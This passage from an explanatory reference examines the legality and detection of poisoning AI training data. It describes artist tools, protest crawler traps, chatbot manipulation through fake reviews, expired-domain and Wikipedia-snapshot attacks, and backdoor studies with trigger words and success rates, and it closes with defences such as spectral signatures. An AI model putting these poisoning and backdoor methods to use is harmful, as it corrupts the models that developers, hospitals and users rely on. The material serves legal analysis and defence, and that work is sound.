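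In Britain, prosecutors would not need to prove damage, but they would need to prove that the publisher knowingly committed an unauthorised act in relation to the developer's computer. The High Court's ruling on the teenager who flooded his former employer with emails helps them, because it held that consent to receive messages does not cover messages meant to disrupt. But the teenager sent the emails himself, whereas the developer's own crawler collects what the publisher has posted. The European data-interference offence fits even less well, because the publisher does not alter any data the developer already holds.

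### When a crawler ignores a refusal

Website owners can use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. The law firm Ropes & Gray says in a guide to web scraping that the file cannot block crawlers and that people have traditionally treated it as voluntary. Some legal scholars argue that ignoring it could be a breach of contract or help to prove a civil wrong. Terms of use are usually binding if a visitor clicks to accept them, but American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that are only posted on a page. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, relying on its user agreement, and alleges that Anthropic also bypassed its robots.txt instructions.

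A publisher accused of poisoning has a better defence if the developer's crawler ignored a robots.txt file that refused it access. The refusal shows that the publisher did not invite the developer, and it may also weaken the evidence of intent. If an artist puts altered pictures only in a part of the site that robots.txt closes to AI crawlers, they can reach only a developer whose crawler disregards the file. The artist can then say that nobody was supposed to train on them, but a prosecutor would ask why the artist altered them if so.

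Owners may not do whatever they like to people who ignore their refusal. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's highest court upheld damages for a trespasser injured by a shotgun trap that the owners had set in an empty farmhouse. The law protects people's bodies far more strictly than it protects models, but the case shows that trespassers keep some rights.

The developer harmed may also not be the one who ignored the refusal, because developers often train on datasets that somebody else collected. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the programs that download these datasets ignore robots.txt.

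Large companies may be feeding false data to crawlers as well. Nozzle, a firm that tracks search rankings, claims that Google began serving misleading search results to automated visitors on 20 September 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers*. When Nozzle repeated a search, it found that 88.5% of the websites reappeared in ordinary results, but only 20.7% did in the suspect ones. Nozzle is guessing at Google's motive. If it is right, a ban on giving false data to crawlers would apply to Google as well as to artists, unless the ban had an exception for self-protection.

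### Whether the tools still work

Early tests of Nightshade suggested that developers would struggle to remove it. Shan and colleagues tried discarding images that looked unusual to a model, images that did not match their captions, and the captions themselves. None of these methods lowered the attack's success rate by more than about six percentage points.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) broke the protection by using the public tools to produce many poisoned images and training a system to recognise the changes those tools make. The system identified 99.98% of Nightshade images without wrongly flagging any clean ones, and could then remove the poison.

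Developers may not need a special tool to remove such protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with instructions such as "Denoise the image". This defeated six kinds of protection, including Mist, which resembles Glaze, and worked better than methods designed for the purpose. The tests did not include Nightshade. More capable models removed the protection better, which is a problem for artists because a picture already posted online cannot be given stronger protection later.

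Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade would serve its purpose even if detected, because a developer who spotted the poison would leave the picture out of the training data, as the artist wanted. LightShed undermines this argument because it lets a developer clean the picture and train on it anyway. That developer may avoid the damage but has plainly noticed the artist's objection, which could count against them in a copyright case.

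For text, a newer tool called ShieldFont replaces about a quarter of the words in a web page's code, while a special font displays the correct words on the reader's screen. A crawler that reads only the code might collect "The knight rode his engine into battle" where a person sees "horse". *ShieldFont Explained* (Lisickis, 2026) notes that anyone who downloads the font can reverse the changes. The tool's makers accept this and rely on the cost of doing so for every page to deter crawlers.

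ShieldFont's history shows how hard it is to separate protection from attack. According to Lisickis, its first version made the text so odd that data filters rejected every page, which would have kept the writing out of training. The makers then chose subtler substitutions that were more likely to pass. In their own tests, a strict filter still rejected over 90% of the pages it would otherwise have accepted. But a prosecutor could ask why a writer who only wanted to be left out would need text that passes the filter. The writer could answer that developers will stop taking pages only if taking them causes trouble.

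Using a poisoning tool isn't necessarily legal just because the tool is weak. An American protester could in theory be guilty of an attempt even if a filter removes the poison.

### Poisoning as protest

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. A crawler that follows them collects an almost endless supply of computer code containing deliberate errors. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes a statement on the project's website that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

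That statement would give a prosecutor most of what they need to prove intent. The people who run the fountain also supply the data, and a website owner who hides the links knowingly directs crawlers to it. Neither is protecting a particular picture or article. A speech defence is also weak, because the code is meant for crawlers, not human readers. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the errors reached a model and impaired it, or that the protesters had gone far enough to commit an attempt. Prosecutors would have little reason to bring either charge against a site owner who adds one link and does nothing more.

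Nepenthes is a milder tool. It traps crawlers in an endless series of generated pages that link only to more such pages. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, website owners can use it to protect their own content or "offensively", to waste a developer's time and computing power. Protecting content this way looks like a reasonable means of keeping crawlers busy, and a developer can avoid the trap by obeying the site's instructions. Offensive use is harder to justify, but the crawler is still doing what its operator built it to do.

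Some supporters describe poisoning as civil disobedience. An April article on the technology site Stuff (2026) compares it to the bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat, and to hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023) make a broader case for "technologies of resistance" to AI, which restore control to people whose data others collect. Most artists cannot afford a copyright case, and the law is slow, so it is easy to see why this appeals to them.

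Poisoning training data is more like salting the sugar than like Parks's protest. The philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public breach of the law by people who accept the legal consequences. Parks broke the law openly, but poison works only if the developer fails to notice it. Even genuine civil disobedience is illegal. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to let protesters who had disrupted a tax office argue that they had acted out of necessity, because the law they broke was not what they were protesting against. A protester who called their poisoning civil disobedience in court could hurt their own case.

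Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, sympathises with artists and agrees that models are easy to manipulate, but doubts that manipulating them is really resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online.

A more serious objection is that poisoning could harm bystanders. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that hospitals, banks and government agencies could suffer more than the big AI companies, because these institutions often use narrower datasets with fewer checks. Protest pages aimed at general crawlers are unlikely to end up in a hospital's own records, so the more plausible danger is that the hospital buys a product built on a poisoned general model. Protesters can reply that developers should check what they train on, which has some force against the developer but does not address the harm to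 patients. That harm also matters in law, because the longer American sentences for damage can apply when the damage leads to injury or interferes with medical care.

### Marketing and what a chatbot looks up

Companies have a more ordinary reason to influence chatbots, because many people now ask them what to buy. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means publishing material in a form that chatbots are likely to find, quote and recommend. It can be honest, but an investigation on Chinese television in March 2026 showed how easily it can be used to mislead. Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* describes how an industry insider made up a smart wristband and published more than twenty fake reviews and rankings of it. Within hours, at least two AI models listed it among their top recommendations. The Chinese outlet 数据猿 adds that the wristband, called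 the Apollo-9, supposedly had "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level" battery life.

The speed suggests that what the broadcast called "AI poisoning" did not involve training. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and write an answer from the pages they find. The pages affect that answer but don't change the model's weights. A journalist quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* used the same route when he invented a hot-dog-eating championship for technology reporters and ranked himself first. Leading chatbots repeated the story in less than a day. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes how a Reddit group devoted to poisoning got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. That probably happened through web search too.

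A false page that a chatbot only looks up is therefore not interference with training. But if the page stays online, a crawler may collect it to train the next model, and the publisher may not know or care whether the page is looked up or used in training. A ban on interfering with training would have to distinguish the two cases, but a law against false advertising would not.

Chinese regulators have mostly dealt with GEO through advertising and competition law. In February 2026, a month before the broadcast, the internet regulator included data poisoning and the abuse of GEO in a campaign against misuse of AI, according to 数据猿. In April the market regulator made AI poisoning one of its priorities for internet advertising. In September the advertising industry published a voluntary five-part standard meant to distinguish optimisation from manipulation.

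The fines so far have been small. IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉"虚假宣传"，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* reports that the Shenzhen regulator fined a company 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for false promotion, because it had made up industry scores and posted them on social media so that AI models would quote them. In June, a Beijing district regulator imposed the same fine on a company that had invented its customer rating, market share and renewal rate. The Beijing regulator also said the company had interfered with the normal operation of AI search products.

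The Beijing regulator's claim of interference is doubtful. 陈 and 朱 (2026), competition-law specialists at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO"优化"与"投毒"边界* that a model which quotes false information has not necessarily been obstructed in the legal sense. False promotion is easier to prove, since regulators need not show that any model used the claims or that anyone believed them. 陈 and 朱 see a harder case in a company that publishes many statements, none clearly false, that together mislead. Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes judging GEO by its truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality, which would give regulators a way to approach such cases.

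The American intentional-damage offence fits commercial GEO badly because marketers publish on their own sites or on platforms that accept posts, and they want the chatbot to work well enough that customers trust it. The harm falls mainly on consumers and honest competitors, who are already protected by American and British laws against deceptive advertising and fake reviews. If the false claims are part of a scheme to take people's money, American prosecutors could also charge wire fraud. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), wire-fraud law will probably cover many financially harmful attacks on AI that computer-crime law does not.

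Propagandists use similar methods for political ends. The Russian-linked Pravda network is the best-known example, and its articles could reach a chatbot through either route. China's Ministry of State Security warns that hostile foreign forces are using GEO to spread rumours, though 数据猿's account of the warning gives no specific case. Western lawyers have also considered similar methods. Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) mentions a discussion of the legal authority under which the American military could carry out data poisoning.

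Political lies on a public website are usually lawful in the United States, although people working for a foreign government may have to register as its agents. Such lies also do not clearly amount to coercion, which the international rule against intervention requires. A government that hides a trigger in such material to plant a backdoor in a model trained on it is doing more than making an argument, and an ordinary computer-crime charge becomes more plausible against anyone involved whom the victim's courts can reach.

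### Buying the addresses in a public dataset

If an image dataset contains only captions and web addresses, an attacker can buy any listed domain that has expired and replace the pictures there.

Carlini and colleagues studied ten such datasets and calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. In LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. Some addresses in COYO-700M had expired before it came out, because collecting the data took nearly a year.

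To find out whether anyone still downloaded the old datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team served no pictures and left a notice explaining the research and offering to return the domains.

The team then tested the poison on its own copy of LAION-400M. It could not change the captions set by the dataset's publisher, so it chose ones whose images an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In a second test, the poison made a safety filter treat a harmless picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

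The researchers found no sign that anyone had done this. One of the larger domains in an older dataset had changed hands and now returned advertisements instead of pictures. Its new owner had altered other people's training data, apparently without meaning to, which is why any offence has to require intent on the buyer's part. Most of the datasets' maintainers have since added hashes, but several newer datasets still lack them.

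A deliberate attacker has a weak defence. They own the domain and need nobody's permission to post a picture there, and the developer's software requests it. But they have no work to protect, and they want the developer to take the picture. They also rely on the developer believing that the address still leads to the original picture, as the caption implies. The speech argument is also weak, because nobody visits an abandoned address to read what is there. This is the clearest example of knowingly causing a harmful transmission. The British argument that the developer never consented to a disguised substitute is also stronger here than against an artist. Prosecutors would still have to show that a poisoned model counts as damaged.

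Security researchers who buy domains only to measure the risk are in a much safer legal position, because they intend no damage. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Carlini and colleagues described a related attack on Wikipedia. Volunteers normally remove vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its articles twice a month, and an attacker can predict almost exactly when it will copy each page. A false edit made just before then stays in the copy that developers download, even if a volunteer soon corrects the live page. The attacker in this case changes data on somebody else's computers. Wikipedia invites edits but not deliberate falsehoods, so a prosecutor could argue that the false edit impairs the integrity of Wikipedia's own data, without having to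 prove anything about a model.

### The likely legal answers

| What the publisher does | Best point for the defence | Best point against | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters their own pictures with Nightshade | The developer took the work uninvited, perhaps against the site's instructions | The tool is designed to corrupt a model for all its users | Probably lawful, though untested; the risk grows if many artists coordinate an attack |
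| Serves corrupted text to crawlers as a protest | The material is on their own site, and the crawler chose to collect it | An open declaration that they want to cause damage | Unsettled; an American charge of intentional damage is plausible if the protester's poison impaired a model |
| Floods the web with marketing or propaganda | They want the chatbot to work, and may never affect its training | False claims mislead customers or voters | Rarely a computer crime; false marketing breaks advertising or competition law, while political lies are often lawful |
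| Buys expired domains and replaces the pictures | They own the domain | A secret substitution, with no work of their own to protect | The most likely of the four to be a crime in the United States and Britain; doubtful under the European data-interference offence |

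## Drafting a specific ban

Anyone prosecuting the buyer of an expired domain, or the supplier of a poisoned dataset, has to rely on general offences. A legislature could instead create a specific offence of interfering with machine-learning training. As of early December 2026, none appears to have done so.

### Whether a new offence is needed

General computer-crime law already covers crude sabotage, as the engineer Wang's prison sentence in Beijing shows. A new offence would add most where that law is weak. American law does not cover insiders who act recklessly, and the European data offence probably does not cover a supplier who corrupts labels before delivery. Courts have also not decided whether a model that has always had a backdoor counts as damaged.

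Widening the definition of "damage" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might settle the doubt about backdoors. *Zero-Day Delivery*, Mohr's 2024 article on military logistics, proposes that Congress include any impairment to the output of a program or system. Mohr mainly wants to reach people who fool a finished model, as researchers at the Chinese company Tencent did in 2019 when they used a sticker on the road to make a Tesla veer off it. This leaves the model unchanged, so it probably causes no damage under the present definition.

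The amendment could also help prosecute interference with training. A model is the output of the program that trains it, so a prosecutor could call a backdoored model an impaired output without showing that it had ever worked properly. But the same wording might expose users to a federal damage charge for persuading a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. Mohr concedes that it is unclear what impairing an output means, and that operators might blame a hacker for errors the hacker did not cause.

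He would also leave poisoning through public data outside the Act. He argues that the operator chooses to download that data and accepts the risk, and that treating every upload as a transmission could create overwhelming liability. He thinks the military should instead avoid training these systems on open data, but that is hardly practical for a company building a general chatbot.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the law unchanged. General offences survive changes in technology better than lists of current methods do, and each new offence lets prosecutors add another charge for the same conduct. The need for a specific ban would be clearer if courts were acquitting people who had plainly sabotaged a model, but very few cases of model sabotage have reached the courts.

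### What Congress has proposed

American bills mention interference with training fairly often, but they treat it as a risk to track and guard against, not as a crime. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which never became law, defined an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit to subvert a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability without authorisation. It listed data poisoning as one such technique. NIST would have added these weaknesses to its national database and collected voluntary reports of incidents.

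A criminal ban could borrow much of that definition, but not the words "third party", which suggest an outsider. Wang and ByteDance's former intern were insiders. The bill's definition of "counter-artificial intelligence" is riskier because it includes techniques for learning how to manipulate a system in order to subvert it. An offence based on it could punish someone who had only studied a model with bad intentions.

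In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would class unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" and have a federal centre write guidance on model tampering and data poisoning. Its table of contents lists no tampering offence, and its part on AI fraud concerns financial crimes and the impersonation of federal officials. The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, so a poisoned hospital model would usually not qualify.

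The draft could obstruct a state ban. For three years, it would stop states enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", but not their general laws. A defendant charged under a state offence specific to AI training could argue that federal law had displaced it. The state would reply that it was regulating sabotage, not development, but it could avoid the argument by charging under its ordinary computer-misuse statute.

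The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety rules went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the language on modified weights.

The wording closest to a ban on sabotage is in an antitrust proposal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, would let AI companies share information about security risks without breaking antitrust law. Those risks include the compromise of a model or training dataset, and compromise through "malicious code, a backdoor, manipulated data". A drafter could reuse that list almost unchanged.

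### How the bills against copying define a wrong

Congress has gone further against model extraction, the copying of a model through mass queries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on 22 April 2026, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). In August, senators introduced a closely related bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act.

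Both bills define an attack as unauthorised extraction, by improper methods, to build or improve another model. Improper methods include getting around an access control, using false credentials, and breaking terms of service that specifically forbid training on the model's answers. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries, coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. Activity that complies with the owner's terms is not an attack.

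Neither bill makes extraction itself a crime. Under the Senate's BLADE Act, the government would publish the names of foreign attackers, restrict exports to them and freeze their American assets. These measures would not apply to an American who copied a model in the same way.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) objects that the House bill relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies, change often and forbid much that is harmless. She would instead target deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and add safe harbours for academic research, open-source development and security testing. Her objection applies more strongly to a criminal offence, because a company could create new crimes by changing its terms. But a contract may be the only document that sets out what a labelling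 contractor is allowed to change, so a court should be able to use it as evidence.

Another bill, introduced on 22 October, would leave NIST and industry to define these copying attacks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. That suits the voluntary standards the bill is meant to produce. But a criminal ban has to tell people in advance what they may not do, so the legislature should write the definition itself.

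### What to protect, and from which acts

A ban can list what it protects: training data, labels, code, settings, checkpoints, weights, tests and reward signals, which are the scores used to train a model in reinforcement learning. A list gives people fair warning but will miss anything developers invent later. A general phrase such as "anything that determines what a model learns" would last longer, but it would cover most of the public web. It could work if limited to material that a developer already uses or has arranged to use. Either version should include tests, because changing a test can let a ruined model pass even though its weights are untouched.

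The simplest list of forbidden acts covers altering, deleting or blocking access to stored material and disrupting a training run. Police and courts would find it easy to apply, but it would not cover a supplier who poisons a dataset before selling it. Adding deceptive supply to the list would cover this, but customers might then go to the police over datasets that are merely disappointing.

### Whose permission counts

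If only the developer's permission counted, it would be easy to check. However, a developer that trains on a shared supercomputer, as the Apertus team did, shouldn't be able to authorise damage to other users' work. Requiring permission from whoever is responsible for each component would protect those users too, but a prosecutor would then have to work out who controlled each one.

The bills against copying refer to the "owner", meaning the American person or company with the legal rights to restrict access to the model. That works for a closed model, which usually has one owner, but it works badly for a training dataset, in which many people may have rights. It is easier to establish who is responsible for the stored copy of a dataset than who owns everything in it.

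The limits of permission can come from written rules or from normal practice. Written rules are clearer, but a company that never wrote any would be unprotected even against someone like Michael Thomas, who deleted his employer's backups. A ban based on normal practice would cover him, but a researcher whose job is to try unusual things would have less warning of what it forbids.

### Intention, recklessness or carelessness

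Careless interference with training should not be a crime. An offence of negligent interference would have made suspects of the Apertus engineers, who published an honest account of their mistakes, and it would discourage other teams from disclosing theirs.

The realistic choice is between requiring intention and requiring recklessness. A recklessness test would cover someone who knowingly risks other people's work with an untested patch. But training research largely involves taking known risks, and a jury might struggle to tell a bold experiment from an unreasonable one. An intention test would protect experimenters, but some people who cause expensive damage would face only dismissal or a civil claim.

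Intent is harder to prove, so a drafter might follow the bills against copying and list circumstances from which a court may infer intent. For tampering, these could include a false description of a change, the use of somebody else's login, or attempts to avoid logging. However, a court might start to treat the list as proof, when a researcher who works at night and describes changes badly may only be disorganised.

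### Harm and trivial cases

If the prosecutor must prove that the act harmed a run or a model, people whose efforts had no effect would not be guilty of the offence. But the developer may have to train a second model without the poisoned data to show the difference. Mohr imagines a military supply model with a backdoor that halves one command's ammunition whenever another command orders 10,000 gallons of fuel. The backdoor causes no shortage until that order arrives, but few people would want the law to wait until then.

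British law avoids this problem by not requiring actual impairment, but it can therefore cover attempts that had no chance of succeeding. A legislature could reduce this drawback by making the sentence depend on the harm.

The ban also needs to filter out trivial cases. A financial threshold like the American one is easy to state, but a costly investigation can push a trivial case over it, and low-cost poisoning of an important model might fall below it. A test of whether the act could have had more than a trivial effect on the model or the run handles a backdoor planted through a few hundred documents better, but it requires paying experts to argue about what the effect would have been.

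### Exceptions

Researchers have reason to fear a broad hacking law. In 2016, academics who planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating false profiles, in breach of the sites' terms, sued the US government because they feared prosecution. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2020 after concluding that breaking such terms was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the case had taken nearly four years.

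The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy partly addresses this fear. It protects good-faith security research, which means testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort money does not qualify. Mohr argues that widening the Act is less worrying because the same policy opposes prosecuting mere breaches of terms of use.

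That is a weak foundation for a wider law. The department can change its policy at any time, and the policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. The policy also defines research as accessing a computer, so it doesn't clearly protect someone who tests whether a developer's filters catch a false example on a public website. An exception in the statute itself would protect researchers more reliably.

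A legislature could make good faith a defence that the researcher has to prove, or require the prosecutor to disprove it once there is some evidence for it. The first approach makes convictions easier, but honest researchers would have to prove their good faith at trial. Either way, the exception should require the tester to warn the developer before a run uses the altered material, because nobody can reliably remove an example's influence from a model after training. Ordinary security research does not need this condition, since a tester can usually undo a change to a website. Researchers who poison their own copy of a dataset, as Carlini and colleagues did, do not need the exception.

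Authorised testing needs none either, provided everyone whose systems the test could affect has given permission. A company that hires testers to attack a run on rented machines should also get the machine owner's agreement.

Artists need clearer protection from the ban. An exception could cover anyone who alters and publishes their own work, but an attacker could then use it by drawing a few pictures and hiding a trigger in them. Limiting the exception to people who tell crawlers to keep out would exclude many such attackers, but also artists who post on platforms where they can't set that instruction. The broader exception seems better, as long as it does not cover people who pass their material off as somebody else's.

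Reporting wrongdoing should never count as interference. The House's Great American AI Act draft would protect employees and contractors from retaliation when they report AI-related violations to regulators, Congress or a manager, but only for a "lawful act". It would therefore not protect an employee who corrupts a run to stop a model they think is dangerous. That seems right in most cases, since colleagues could not trust any run if each employee were allowed to secretly sabotage it. If the danger is immediate, the employee would have to rely on the general law of necessity.

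Governments will want an exception for themselves. The BLADE Act exempts authorised American intelligence, law-enforcement and national-security activities from its sanctions. A ban could go further and excuse any official acting lawfully under their own country's law. That would be even-handed, but it would also protect foreign officials who sabotage training. Excusing only acts authorised by the enacting country's statutes or courts is more practical, though it weakens that country's complaint when another government does the same.

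### An illustrative clause

This reference offers the following clause as its own illustration. No legislature has proposed it, and it leaves out penalties.

1. A person commits an offence if, knowing that they lack permission and intending to impair a training run, the resulting model or its tests, they:
   - alter, add to, delete or withhold training material that somebody holds for the run;
   - delay or stop the run; or
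   - supply training material for the run.
2. "Training material" means anything that a developer uses, or has arranged to use, to train or test a model, including data, labels, code, settings, checkpoints, weights and reward signals.
3. To "impair" includes making a model behave in a way that the person knows its developer does not want.
4. Permission must come from whoever is responsible for the material or machines affected, and must cover the particular act. Permission obtained by deception does not count. Breaking terms of service does not by itself prove a lack of permission.
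5. The offence does not cover an act that could have had only a trivial effect.
6. A person does not commit the offence by:
   - altering and publishing their own work, unless they pass it off as somebody else's;
   - testing security in good faith, if they take reasonable care to avoid harm and warn the developer before a run uses the altered material;
   - reporting suspected wrongdoing; or
   - doing what a statute or court order authorises.
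7. Once there is some evidence that an exception applies, the prosecutor must disprove it.

### Testing the clause on five cases

**An insider alters code.** An engineer who may edit the training code changes one line so that the random numbers repeat, and describes the change as a speed improvement. The engineer's right to edit the file is no defence, because nobody gave permission for this act. The false description is good evidence that the engineer acted intentionally and knew they lacked permission. An engineer who makes the same change openly, as an experiment, commits no offence, even if it wastes a week of computing. Someone who secretly weakens a model's refusals to make it more useful is guilty if they know the company doesn't want the change.

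The exception protects artists who run Nightshade on their own pictures and post them, whatever they hope will happen to models that train on the pictures. It would not cover someone who buys an expired domain and passes off new pictures as the originals. The clause is less clear about protesters who serve faulty code to any crawler. They have no work of their own to protect, but a court would have to decide whether they had supplied the code for a training run.

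Suppose a researcher demonstrates a flaw by slipping a harmless marked example into a chatbot's feedback system, and tells the company the same day, before the next training run. The research exception applies. It no longer applies if the researcher delays telling the company until the new model is ready, to publish a more dramatic result. The prosecutor would still have to prove an intention to impair, and a marker that only demonstrates the flaw might not be enough.

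An engineer whose faulty script erases a dataset is not guilty, because they did not intend to impair anything. Wang's case is harder because, according to prosecutors, he wanted storage space, and harming the other department was probably not his aim. A court could still find intention if he was virtually certain that the department needed the files. If he only suspected it, he would not be guilty under this clause, but he would be under a version that covered recklessness.

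**A vendor sells bad labels.** A supplier who hides a trigger in its example conversations is guilty, because the developer accepted the file under a false description. If the supplier's staff made thousands of honest errors instead, it faces only a contract dispute. A harder case is a company that promises labels by doctors and secretly has a cheap model write them. It has deceived its customer to save money, but if it believed the labels were good enough, it did not intend to impair anything, so ordinary fraud law suits its case better.

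## Detecting poisoned data and tampered training code

A vendor who hides a trigger in the labels it supplies, or an engineer who secretly makes the random numbers in training code repeat, can be charged only if somebody notices. Developers have to find such changes among billions of documents and thousands of files, usually without knowing whether any exist.

### How little poison is enough

The often-quoted figure of 250 documents comes from an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model normally read about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest read over 20 times as much as the smallest. The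 team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran each combination three times. Including extra runs in which the two smaller sizes read half or double the usual amount, they trained 72 models.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the hidden behaviour was to write gibberish after it. The team gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output, which is roughly how surprising each token is. An increase of 50 means the text has visibly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in all four model sizes, but 100 documents were not enough for any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

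In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Earlier researchers had assumed that a poisoner needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues also found that the share mattered little when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to stop refusing requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

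The study did not show that a backdoor planted in early training survives the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. In a side experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It added that defenders have some advantage, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can then examine both the data and the model.

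Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion weights to act as agents that type commands into a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the early training text and kept all the later stages clean. On 92.7% of test prompts containing the trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With a different trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

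This more harmful backdoor needed far more poisoned documents. By the team's figures, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, though the team ran that test only once. So 250 documents is a poor guide to how many a dangerous backdoor needs.

Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded 13.1% of the time on their smallest model and 92.7% on their largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison meant to make models prefer one of two rivals. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models: one with 65 million weights kept about 40% of it, and one with 1.3 billion kept under 15%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a later stage of clean training switched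 off a backdoor that poisoned fine-tuning had planted. The attacks differ, and all these models are small by current standards. Nobody appears to have repeated the 250-document test on a model the size of today's leading ones.

Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger. In early 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested the effect of false medical information in training data. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, says that even a small amount of misinformation produced models that could endanger patients. According to TechSpot, the team used the Pile, a well-known collection of training text, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on a medical topic with AI-written misinformation. The resulting models gave more harmful answers on that topic and on unrelated medical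 subjects.

The team then reduced the amount of poisoned text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the study's finding that 2,000 false articles about vaccines, 0.001% of the training text, increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that level, but that figure presumably includes mistakes an unpoisoned model would make.

### Searching the training data

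Developers usually remove duplicates to save computing time, and this also limits the effect of poisoned data. Software computes a hash of each document and deletes all but one copy of any that match. To find near-copies, it breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and compares these runs across documents. Somebody who posts the same false page on a thousand websites then contributes one document instead of a thousand. However, removing duplicates does not reveal whether the remaining copy is true.

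A developer can also check where each document came from, if it recorded the web address and the date of collection. It can look for domains that changed hands after a dataset's publisher listed them, files that no longer match their published hashes, and clusters of pages on one unusual subject from a few new sites. These checks also give investigators a lead to the website's owner. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. They warn that filters would have to catch nearly all the poisoned data, because an attack needs so little of it.

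Another approach is to look for text that is statistically odd. A small, trusted language model can measure the perplexity of every document, and gibberish will score very high. This would probably have found many of the poisoned documents in the 250-document study. It would not find fluent medical misinformation, which somebody has to check against the facts. It would also flag plenty of harmless text, such as tables, old poetry and languages that were rare in the small model's training data.

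The spectral-signature method looks for oddities in how a model represents its training examples. Tran, Li and Madry's *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced it for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label, such as every picture labelled "dog". For each example *x*, record *R*(*x*), the list of numbers that the model computes internally just before giving its answer.
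3. Calculate the average of these lists, *R̄*, and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction *v* along which the remaining differences vary most. In linear algebra this is the top right singular vector of the table of differences.
5. Give each example the score ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)², which measures how far it lies from the average in that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train the model again.

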